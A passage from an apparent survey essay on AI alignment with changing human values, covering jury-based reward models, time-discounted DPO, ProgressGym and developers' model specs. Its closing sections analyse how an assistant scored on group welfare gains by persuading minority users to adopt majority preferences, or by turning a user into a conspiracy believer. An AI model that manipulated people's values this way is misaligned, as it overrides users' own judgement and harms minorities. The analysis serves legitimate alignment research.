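Suppose two scoring functions are enough to model people's tastes in restaurants, one for spiciness and one for quiet. The Thai place scores 3 and 1, and the steakhouse scores 0 and 2. Ann's weights are 1 and 0.5, so her model gives the Thai place 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the steakhouse 1. Bob's weights are −0.5 and 1, so his model gives the Thai place −0.5 and the steakhouse 2. If Ann stops liking spicy food, the assistant has to find two new weights for her but can keep the scoring functions and Bob's weights. Scoring functions learned from real data rarely have such clear meanings.

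To learn the functions, developers need a large set of comparisons that records who made each one. They then fit the functions and weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The method assumes, as the kidney studies did, that people choose more reliably when the two scores are further apart. Freedman takes this step from earlier work on personalised reward models and cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

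*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents a population by a set of reward functions, without needing a record of who chose what. For any two answers, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. The paper reports that its sets came closer to this match than even the best single reward function could. The method doesn't require sorting people into groups in advance, but no function represents a particular person, so the system couldn't tell that Bob keeps losing.

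### A jury that votes on each answer

In the second stage of Freedman's method, a language model writes several candidate answers to a user's question. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick the answer the user receives.

Ordinary reward models also combine people's preferences, but less visibly. Freedman cites a proof that pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking. When voting is a separate step, an auditor can check how each juror ranked the candidates, and the operator can replace the voting rule.

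Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. She chose it because language models tend to write several near-copies of the same answer, and with instant-runoff voting an extra copy doesn't change which position wins. Plurality voting counts only first-place votes, so three copies of a popular answer could split its supporters and let a less popular answer win.

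In the third stage, carried out later when values may have changed, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The developers keep the scoring functions fixed and fit only the new people's weights, which requires very little computing. The new models then join the pool of potential jurors. This method responds only to changes that have already happened, while ProgressGym, a project covered in the next section, also tries to predict future changes.

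Freedman suggests that a jury may also be harder to exploit than a single reward model, because an answer would have to exploit errors in many different models at once. But the models all use the same scoring functions, so they share any errors in those functions. If the function for quiet gives a high score to restaurants that have closed down, every juror that gives weight to quiet will overrate them.

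The jury also keeps no record of who lost earlier votes, so the method can keep up with changing values without achieving temporal pluralism as Klassen and colleagues define it. A developer could replace the voting rule with one of Lackner's, but the system would then have to keep the same jurors from one decision to the next. Freedman's experiment draws them at random.

### Simulated jurors from three centuries

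Nobody can collect preferences from future people, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had six weights, one for each moral concern in a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

Freedman set each century's average weights by hand rather than estimating them from historical data. The weights express a broad assumption that people in earlier periods cared more about authority, purity, loyalty and proportionality and less about equality. Three-quarters of the 16th-century people are "traditionalists", who give a lot of weight to authority and purity and a negative weight to equality, and the rest are "reformists". The 20th century is half traditionalist and half liberal, and the 21st is 70% progressive and 30% conservative. Individuals vary randomly around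 these averages.

She didn't learn the scoring functions from data either. Each of the six returns one of six ratings attached to every answer. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the answers, and two fresh copies of it rated them.

Every simulated person made 20 comparisons between answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy, with some randomness in their choices. Freedman estimated each person's six weights from these comparisons and used them to rank answers to three other questions. Depending on the century, the estimated weights put 86% to 91% of pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights, compared with 50% for guessing. So 20 noisy choices are enough to estimate the six weights fairly well. But the simulated people decided by adding up six weighted ratings, as the method assumes, so this doesn't show how well it would work for people who decide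 in other ways.

The three test questions were about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft, with ten possible answers each. For each century, Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 people, and she drew another 200 mixed juries with ten people from each century. The juries voted by plurality, Borda count, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. With juries from a single century, the same answer won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, this happened for only one of the three questions.

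The rules can give different results, for example on the question of whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table shows the results of applying the average weights of four of the simulated groups to three of the ten answers.

| Group | No, God put men in charge | Women have earned the vote through war work | Yes, without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalists | 7.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
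| 20th-century traditionalists | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| 20th-century liberals | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 21st-century progressives | −3.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

The traditionalists of both centuries put the refusal first. In the mixed juries, it won most often under plurality and instant-runoff voting, which depend on first places. All four groups give the answer about war work a fairly high score, and it won most often under the Borda count and Copeland's method, which use the whole ranking. The choice of voting rule could therefore determine whether the system tells its users that women should have fewer rights than men.

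Chance also affected the results, since these winners came first in only 55% to 67% of the mixed juries. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting came first in just 41%. A system that drew a new jury of 30 for every user would often give different users different answers to the same moral question.

The differences between the centuries aren't evidence about history. Freedman acknowledges that the winners chosen by people with similar values largely follow from how she constructed the groups. The simulated people also differ greatly from real ones. Under all four rules, for example, the 20th-century juries most often chose the answer that the state should punish witches, because the simulated traditionalists value authority and purity and that answer scores highly on both. Few real traditionalists in 20th-century Europe or America would have agreed, mainly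 because they no longer believed in witches, a change in factual beliefs that six moral weights can't represent.

### How far the jury can fall behind

A working system would recruit new people much more often than once a century. Freedman proposes a *sliding-window jury*. At each step, the developers recruit $N$ new people, fit their weights, and discard the model of anyone who joined $\omega$ or more steps ago. The remaining $\omega N$ people form the jury.

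She proves a limit on how much the jury's values can differ from the population's. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank the answers, so the proof uses only the direction of the weights. Each person becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The difference between two groups is the smallest average distance that the points of one group would have to move to match the other. It can be at most 2, when the groups are at opposite points. The limit is

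$$\text{difference}\le\text{estimation}+\text{sampling}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

*Estimation* error is the average distance between jurors' fitted values and their real ones. It includes the effect of noise in people's answers. Asking each person more questions reduces it, but recruiting more people doesn't. *Sampling* error arises because a limited number of jurors can't match the population exactly. The last term, *staleness*, arises because some jurors joined when the population had different values. Here $\delta$ is the most that the population's values can move in one step.

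If the window is ten steps long, jurors joined between zero and nine steps ago, or 4.5 steps ago on average. If values move by at most 0.02 per step, staleness adds at most 4.5 × 0.02 = 0.09.

A shorter window reduces staleness but leaves fewer jurors. With six scoring functions, Freedman expects sampling error to fall at least roughly as fast as the fifth root of the number of jurors rises. At that rate, halving the error takes about 32 times as many jurors. The table shows the trade-off, assuming that the developers recruit 30 people per step and that a jury of 30 has a sampling error of 0.30.

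| Window in steps | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

With these numbers, a window of about five steps is best, and the best window would be shorter if values changed faster. Choosing a window this way requires $\delta$, which developers can only estimate from surveys. The proof also assumes that the recruits are a random sample of the population, but people who agree to compare chatbot answers may have unusual values. Freedman didn't include the sliding window in her experiment.

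### What the old scoring functions miss

The error limit applies only to values that the original scoring functions can express. Suppose Ann and many other people become vegetarians for moral reasons, but the assistant still has only its functions for spiciness and quiet. No pair of weights can represent this change. If most of the spicy dishes in the comparisons contain no meat, the method will give spiciness more weight for Ann, and the assistant may book a restaurant known for spicy ribs. The measured difference between jury and population could still be zero, because the proof defines each person's position as the best approximation that the existing functions allow.

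Developers could look for such changes by testing how well the refitted models predict choices held back from the fitting. If the predictions get worse from year to year, the scoring functions may be out of date. But the third stage reuses questions from the original dataset. If none of them involved meat, Ann's answers would not show the change. Developers would therefore have to keep adding new questions and occasionally pay for a new basis.

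*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that methods that choose a set of reward models in advance cope badly when preferences change. It proposes that a model infer the reward function from example comparisons in its input, without retraining. The method also uses the time people take to choose, since a slow choice suggests a weak preference. The paper shows in theory that this information lets the model adapt correctly to preferences it hasn't seen before.

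A sliding window also raises the question of whose values should count. Most people whose models the developers discard are still alive and affected by the system. The developers assume that new recruits with similar views will represent these people, which is reasonable for a large population if recruitment is fair. But if someone dies or their values change, a ten-step window can give their old model a full vote for up to nine more steps.

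In a fixed group such as the five friends, the same people would answer at every step, so the window would give equal weight to each friend's last ten selves and none to earlier ones. Pettigrew let each person set such weights, but here the developer sets them for everyone by choosing $\omega$.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Developers can also let old answers lose influence gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from last week, so if opinions have changed, it treats the contradictions as noise. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the influence of each comparison by

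$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the current step, $t$ is the step at which somebody made the comparison, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.95$, which they used in several tests, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps. The formula works like past discounting, but it applies to evidence of what people want, not to what they have received.

For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. This limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas the limit for standard methods that assume fixed preferences shrinks with the square root. Halving it therefore takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times. The value of $\gamma$ in the proof depends on the total drift in preferences, which is assumed to be known.

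They tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the preferred answers to opinion-survey questions shifted gradually over 100 steps from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to each question didn't help ordinary DPO much.

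In another test, the preferences switched suddenly from those of one reward model to those of another. NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the comparisons. When the two reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well.

The panel surveys showed that real opinions rarely change that much. Even the large fall in American support for banning interracial marriage would have reversed fewer than half of people's answers. NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO when nothing changed, so using it may do little harm, but this test gives no reason to expect it to help much when opinions change by typical amounts.

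Choosing $\gamma$ without hindsight is also hard. In a third test, where preferences switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. They also compared NS-DPO with a sliding window in a small synthetic test. Both reached similar final accuracy, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps. They attribute this to some useful information remaining in the older comparisons.

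The NS-DPO paper relates its method to the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. NS-DPO treats the latest preferences as the ones that matter, but the model stays fixed after training, so it serves future users according to their past preferences.

It is also unclear how much this kind of training changes the values a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions language models took on various topics during training. The models first learned to imitate example answers, and were then trained with preference optimisation, using DPO or one of two other methods. On two popular datasets, the second stage barely changed the positions the models had acquired in the first.

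Son and colleagues used altered versions of the same two datasets, in which preferences conflicted much more strongly over time. They measured whether the trained model's implied scores ranked two given answers correctly. This measure doesn't show whether the model would take different positions in answers it writes itself.

### Switching between policies after training

A system can also adapt without further training. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it first learn many policies, each best for a different trade-off between objectives. For example, a household robot might have policies that range from cleaning thoroughly to never disturbing anyone. The system starts with a default policy, observes how the user reacts, and switches to another if the reaction suggests that the policy doesn't match the user's preferences. The reaction could be a facial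 expression or a sound, so the user doesn't have to answer questions.

The robot could choose from all its policies each time or move only to a neighbouring one. Small moves look steadier to the user and limit the damage if the robot misreads a reaction, but they slow its response to a large change.

If Ann frowns when the robot starts vacuuming, she may want quiet, or she may just have read some bad news. Harland and colleagues suggest using context and earlier interactions to interpret her reaction. They describe a framework and report no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how well a system could do this. They also warn that a system that reviews its own behaviour could hide problems, and recommend that it explain its changes to the user.

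They accept that the system will always be "one step behind", because it can correct a mistake only after making it, so it may also have to repair the harm. Like Freedman's scoring functions, the objectives are fixed in advance, so the system would miss a new concern that none of them covers. The system can store a preferred policy for each user and load it when that person returns. This works if Ann and Bob use the robot at different times. But if they are in the same room and Ann wants clean floors while Bob wants silence, somebody still has to decide between them.

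### How developers revise their published rules

Developers of widely used chatbots also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Revising such a document changes the intended values more directly than fitting a new reward model does, but the developers still have to train the model to follow the revised version.

Anthropic published the first version of what it calls a constitution for its model, Claude, in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic changed it partly because Claude struggled to apply the earlier instructions to new situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to create training data and to rank responses. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s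 Constitution*, thank Anthropic employees and external reviewers for their feedback. They also list as authors several Claude models, which are earlier versions of the system the document is meant to shape.

OpenAI revises its Model Spec more often. Its *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, mostly in response to new products and newly recognised risks. For example, the September revision added principles for systems that take actions in the world, the October one added guidance on responding to users who show signs of delusions or mania, and the December one added protections for teenagers.

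OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that people from several parts of the company approve the final version. The company usually aims to describe behaviour that it expects to achieve within about three months. It lists four main reasons for revisions: public feedback, problems found internally, changes to its policies, and new capabilities or products. Changes in people's values are not on the list, although they could reach the company through public feedback. OpenAI also wants the document to remain revisable without becoming "an unstable moving target", which is the same balance needed when setting a sliding window or a discount factor.

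The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI describes it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as a reorganisation around underlying values, such as faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

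Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports changes to how a model should keep track of an individual user's values. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and context. It also added a section on using context and memory. If someone comparing job offers has previously said that predictable hours matter to them, the model may use that priority, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

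A simple safeguard against an outdated model of someone's values is for the AI system to state the assumptions behind its choices. If Ann's assistant says that it chose a steakhouse because she likes steak, she can tell it that she no longer eats meat. The assistant then doesn't have to work out from her behaviour whether she has changed her mind. The safeguard works less well when the system acts for many people at once, since most of them will never see the assumptions it makes about them.

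OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and where they didn't, the company adopted some changes, several of which went into the September 2025 revision. OpenAI has also invited the public to comment on the values and trade-offs in the October 2026 version.

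A single survey can show where the document differs from public opinion, but not whether opinion is changing. To measure change, OpenAI would have to ask a new sample some of the same questions at regular intervals, as in the third stage of Freedman's method. Open invitations to comment are a poor substitute because different people may respond to each revision, so an apparent change in values could be only a change in who took part.

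## Learning from past values and predicting later ones

Surveys repeated at regular intervals can also show how old a model's opinions are. Three research groups have compared models' answers with results from different years of the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects since 1981.

### Which period's opinions models express

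In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) took 75 questions that appeared in three successive rounds of the survey and asked models what percentage of people would choose each answer, without naming a country. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fitted the latest round best. But the comparison included only countries whose opinions the models matched fairly well. The researchers seem to have picked those countries by their fit to the latest round, which would favour that round.

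*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models on 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. The models estimated how people in each country would answer ten standard questions, and the paper plots these estimates and the real results on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality.

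When the question named a country but no year, every model placed countries fairly close to their latest survey position. On average, the models' estimates also matched the latest survey better than any earlier one, though the results for individual countries were less clear. For the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the last column of the table gives the share of that movement that appeared in a model's estimates for different years.

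| Model | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57% | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57% | 4.5 years | 56% |

The lags are probably overstated, because no survey comes after the latest one and any error in a model's estimate can therefore only appear as a lag. Picking one of a country's surveys at random would give the latest about 30% of the time, not far below Claude's 36%. The answers may instead be only weakly connected to any particular year.

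*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in individual questions. It collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question and country in two different years. Six models estimated the results for both years. Where opinion had moved noticeably, a model's two estimates were both closer to the result from the same year in 80% to 87% of pairs, and each was closest to its own year's result in only 9% to 15%. Naming the year in the question improved 20% to 44% of the estimates and made a similar share worse.

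These two studies suggest that developers who use a model's general knowledge instead of asking people again would probably underestimate how much people's views have changed. The studies cover only how models estimate what a population thinks, so they don't show which period's morality a model applies when it gives advice.

### Models trained on one period

Researchers have also trained models only on text from one period. Talkie, the largest of those that Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Time Machine Experiments*, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. Yakura and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about moral questions. The answers they chose as representative included the claims that hitting a misbehaving child is justifiable and that marriages between people of different races fail because racial differences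 prevent harmony. Freedman's imagined AI from 1956 might have given some similar answers if it had stayed in use.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of older text and limited its instruction-following examples to vocabulary from historical sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave one of them a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it produced the antisemitic stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model completed a neutral news opening with an ordinary birth notice. The researchers chose not to suppress the prejudice, because historians need to see it.

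Adapting a modern model would take less work, but the model can retain knowledge and style from after the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) reports that showing a modern model examples of period prose didn't make its output consistent with the period's style. Further training on period texts produced output that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical writing.

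Training on period texts alone has limits too. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the correct answers. Commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers, but no model was fully convincing.

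### ProgressGym

A system that has to keep up with changing values needs information about more than one period. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first experimental framework for alignment that includes time. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences will reinforce present-day moral mistakes. As a remedy, they propose *progress alignment*, which means learning from history how moral views change and building this into AI systems.

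They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their centuries.

The framework models alignment as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision model in which the system cannot directly observe the state, here people's values. The system acts by asking a question or making a request, and it observes only the answer, much as Ann's assistant observes that she ordered steak but not why. Each step is a century, and a utility function scores the whole trajectory.

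To compare values, Qiu and colleagues asked a model 5,104 questions and summarised its answers as a list of 19 numbers covering moral rules, values and views of the world. Two lists have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction as vectors, and a lower similarity otherwise. The framework has three tasks.

*PG-Follow* tests whether an AI system can track values as they change. In each century, the system learns from the answers of that century's stand-in model and is scored on how similar its values are to that model's. The total over nine centuries cannot exceed 9.

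*PG-Predict* uses the same sequence of stand-in models but rewards similarity to later centuries. For each century, it takes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. Suppose a system's similarities to three successive centuries are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Its highest similarity is 1 from the first century on, 0.8 from the second on and 0.6 for the third, for a total of 2.4. A system with similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 has a highest similarity of 1 each time, for a total of 3.

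In *PG-Coevolve*, the AI system learns from the human stand-in, and the stand-in also trains on the system's output before moving on to the next century. The score is now higher if the stand-in's values resemble those of later centuries.

### Following and extrapolating

Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm. Both start by having the century's stand-in compare pairs of answers, and record +1 if it prefers the first and −1 if it prefers the second.

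A *lifelong* algorithm trains the AI system on these preferences every century. The *iterative* version continues from the previous century's system, and the *independent* version starts again from the original one. The training method is either DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model.

An *extrapolative* algorithm replaces the latest preferences with a forecast before it trains the system. If $\omega_n$ is the recorded preference in century $n$, a straight-line forecast for the next century is

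$$\tilde\omega_{n+1}=\omega_n+(\omega_n-\omega_{n-1})$$

If the stand-ins preferred the first answer in both of the last two centuries, the forecast is +1. If they switched from the second answer to the first, the forecast is 1 + 2 = +3 for the next century and +5 for the one after. The algorithm therefore pushes the system hardest towards opinions the stand-ins have only just adopted.

The paper labels each version by the number of centuries it looks ahead and the order of the extrapolation. Under its equation, order 1 repeats the latest preferences and order 2 extends them in a straight line. But the paper also describes the method as fitting a polynomial of that order, which would make order 1 a straight line and order 2 a curve. The table gives the results for the first two tasks.

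| Algorithm | Version | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong | Independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| Extrapolative, 1 ahead, order 1 | Iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| Extrapolative, 1 ahead, order 1 | Independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Extrapolative, 2 ahead, order 2 | Iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
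| Extrapolative, 2 ahead, order 2 | Independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

An algorithm that makes no predictions scored highest on the prediction task. With DPO, looking further ahead made the results slightly worse on both tasks. Extrapolation clearly helped only in the independent version with RLHF. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the order-2 algorithm did well with RLHF because it was more stable. Training sometimes damaged a system's ability to follow instructions, and its score then collapsed.

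Results on the third task were mixed. With DPO, the order-2 algorithm scored 38.96 and the lifelong algorithm scored 36.65. With RLHF, the lifelong algorithm scored 38.65, and neither extrapolative algorithm completed the task.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and acknowledge that their stand-in models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on text from the 13th century, and Underwood's results suggest that further training doesn't fully remove traces of the modern text.

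The newer models trained only on period texts might make better stand-ins, but they need far more text than ProgressGym has. Its whole collection has roughly 10 billion tokens covering nine centuries, assuming about four characters per token, while Talkie used 260 billion tokens for a single model. Freedman avoided the problem by setting her simulated people's values by hand.

### The case for forecasting

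A system that only follows people's values can't correct a moral mistake until most people have recognised it. In a society that accepted slavery, such a system would have helped slave owners until opinion turned against them. Qiu and colleagues argue that this tends to reinforce the status quo, and that people today may have moral blind spots. If past changes such as the abolition of slavery and of cruel punishments show a pattern, a system that learned the pattern might make fewer of these mistakes.

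Recent surveys show a rough pattern in how values change. Daryani and colleagues found that nearly all of the 40 countries they studied moved towards secular values and self-expression over about two decades. Someone who extended that trend would have been right about the general direction in most places.

The risk of falling behind current opinion is a weaker argument for forecasting. In almost four-fifths of the pairs that Saha and colleagues collected, opinion moved less than a tenth of the largest possible distance, often over decades. A system that asks people again every year would rarely be far behind. Forecasting matters more if the aim is to improve on current opinion, but the forecast must then predict improvement as well as change.

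### Change need not be progress

One question in the collection by Saha and colleagues is whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern a country. In Bangladesh, 70.1% of people called it "very bad" in 1996, but only 38.9% did in 2018. A straight-line forecast would put the figure at 7.7% in 2040. An AI system that acted on this forecast would become more accepting of military rule before the public did.

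PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give higher scores for similarity to the values of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues treat these scores as a measure of progress, which assumes that later values are better. They say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but this is true only in that they don't list which values should prevail. If a society became tyrannical in its last century, a system that arrived at tyrannical values early would get full marks. To tell progress from decline, the designers would need a moral standard that doesn't depend on dates.

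People also disagree about whether morality has improved. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to compare the present with a century ago. Before talking to an AI model, more than half said that people now value being kind, honest and good less than they did then. That share fell among those who then talked to Talkie.

Trends in values also reverse. In ProgressGym's texts, the prominence of religion peaked in the 16th century and dropped sharply after the 17th, so a forecast from earlier centuries would have predicted the wrong direction. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries whose values clearly reversed direction between surveys, including India, Japan and Indonesia. Four models estimated the path of each country's values, and only 4 of the 24 estimates reproduced the reversal.

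Even a steady trend can't continue forever. In France, the share of people who agreed that the country worries too much about the environment fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach −11.7% in 2030, which is impossible.

### Whose past the texts record

Historical texts also poorly represent the people of their time. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent people who could write and had connections to institutions. Legal documents make up over two-thirds of ProgressGym's collection by length, and almost all of the collection is in English. Laws and court records contain much more about what those in power permitted than about what servants or enslaved people thought of it.

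This can make values appear to change when they haven't. Suppose landowners oppose a right for tenants, tenants support it, and nobody changes their mind for two centuries. If literacy spreads among tenants, landowners might write 90% of the surviving texts from the first century and 60% of those from the second. Support in the texts would then rise from 10% to 40%, and an extrapolative algorithm would forecast 70% for the next century.

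### Acting before people have changed their minds

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Ann will become a vegetarian next year and stops booking steakhouses now. She loses a year of dinners she wanted, and the assistant has made a moral decision that was hers to make. If the prediction is wrong, the assistant may never find out, because its records will show Ann eating vegetarian meals.

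The same objection is more serious in politics. People usually change their minds through argument and experience, and a system that acts on the conclusion it expects them to reach skips both. It also overrules everyone who still disagrees, based on opinions that nobody has yet expressed.

A forecast can be useful even if the system doesn't act as though it had already come true. The assistant could avoid a five-year contract with a steakhouse, or ask Ann whether she still wants so much meat. A developer could use forecasts to choose survey questions on topics where opinion may be about to shift. These uses do little harm if the forecast is wrong, and they leave the decision to the people concerned.

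### Which values should stay fixed

Following and forecasting both assume that a system's values should change. But an instruction to do what people want could also mean doing the particular things they wanted when the developers trained the system.

The main argument for adaptation is that it avoids value lock-in. People may come to care about animal suffering that the developers ignored, or better understand what it means to avoid harm. They could replace a fixed system, but that becomes difficult once many institutions depend on it. Mistakes are also easier to correct in a system built to change.

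Holding some values fixed has advantages too. A system that tracks people's values has to collect information about them, perhaps from private messages or behaviour, and anyone who can falsify this information can steer the system. A fixed rule needs no such monitoring. It is most attractive when it is hard to imagine a legitimate reason to change it, as with a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste. Even there, later generations may need to update the language of the warnings or let engineers in.

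The example of Bangladesh suggests a way to separate fixed values from those that can adapt. A system could adapt to public opinion about most policies but always refuse to help an army seize power, because military rule could take away people's ability to change course later. More generally, the strongest candidates for fixed values are those that keep later change possible, such as letting people find out what a system assumes about them, object to it and replace it. The first generation of developers would still have the power to choose which values are fixed.

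Even temporal pluralism needs something that stays fixed as values change. Suppose the assistant has been dividing dinners between the three friends who want Thai food and the two, Bob and Eve, who want Indian. Then the three decide that the majority should choose every evening. If the assistant adapts to the most common view of fairness, Bob and Eve will never get another Indian dinner. Requiring all five to agree before the rule changes would protect them, but would also let any one friend keep a rule that the other four have good reasons to abandon.

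## When the system changes the values it serves

A temporal pluralism score can go up because people have become more alike. Suppose Ann wants Thai food at all four dinners and Bob wants Indian. The score is their Nash welfare at the end, which is the number of dinners that suited Ann multiplied by the number that suited Bob, judged by their tastes on each evening. If the assistant only books restaurants, the best it can do is two dinners of each kind, for a score of 2 × 2 = 4. If it first persuades Bob to prefer Thai food, it can book Thai every time and score 4 × 4 = 16. It can also score above 4 if it persuades Bob partway through the four dinners.

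| When Bob comes to prefer Thai food | Most balanced result (Ann, Bob) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | (2, 2) | 4 |
| After dinner 3 | (3, 2) | 6 |
| After dinner 2 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| After dinner 1 | (4, 3) | 12 |
| Before dinner 1 | (4, 4) | 16 |

Switching to another welfare function wouldn't remove the incentive, since early persuasion also doubles the sum (from 4 to 8) and the minimum (from 2 to 4). The gain comes entirely from Bob's agreement with Ann. He still likes only one kind of food and is as hard to please as before, so an assistant that served only him would gain nothing by changing his taste. This incentive therefore arises only when a system serves several people.

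It also falls mostly on minorities. Suppose the five friends share ten dinners. Ann and two others want Thai food, while Bob and Eve want Indian. The best split is six Thai dinners and four Indian, with a Nash welfare of $6^3\times4^2=3{,}456$. If the assistant converts Bob to Thai food, the best split becomes eight to two, and the Nash welfare rises to $8^4\times2=8{,}192$. If it converts Ann to Indian food instead, the two groups swap sizes and the best score is still 3,456. Converting Bob also leaves Eve with two Indian dinners instead of four, although nobody has tried to change her mind.

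### Every choice of values has its own incentive

The obvious response is to choose more carefully whose values count. Carroll and colleagues studied how that choice affects a system's incentives, using their dynamic-reward model. In their conspiracy example, the man gives −100 to the first step of conspiracy content and 10 to each step without it, but as a believer he gives 100 to each further step of it. If each step counts by his values at that step, the totals over $H$ steps are

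$$\text{influence: } -100+100(H-1)\qquad\text{leave alone: } 10H$$

Leaving him alone is better over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). Over three or more steps, turning him into a believer is better (100 against 30 at three steps).

Even if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that −100 is too small, a larger penalty only delays the influence. If he gives that first step −10,000, influence becomes worthwhile from step 113 on. He could raise the penalty again for longer periods, but Carroll and colleagues point out that his later self could do the same in the other direction, and the two would keep raising their numbers forever.

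Judging everything by his final values is worse, because the believer's approval then makes influencing him worthwhile for the system even over a single step. Likewise, an assistant that judged Bob's dinners by his final tastes could book Thai food four times and persuade him afterwards to like it.

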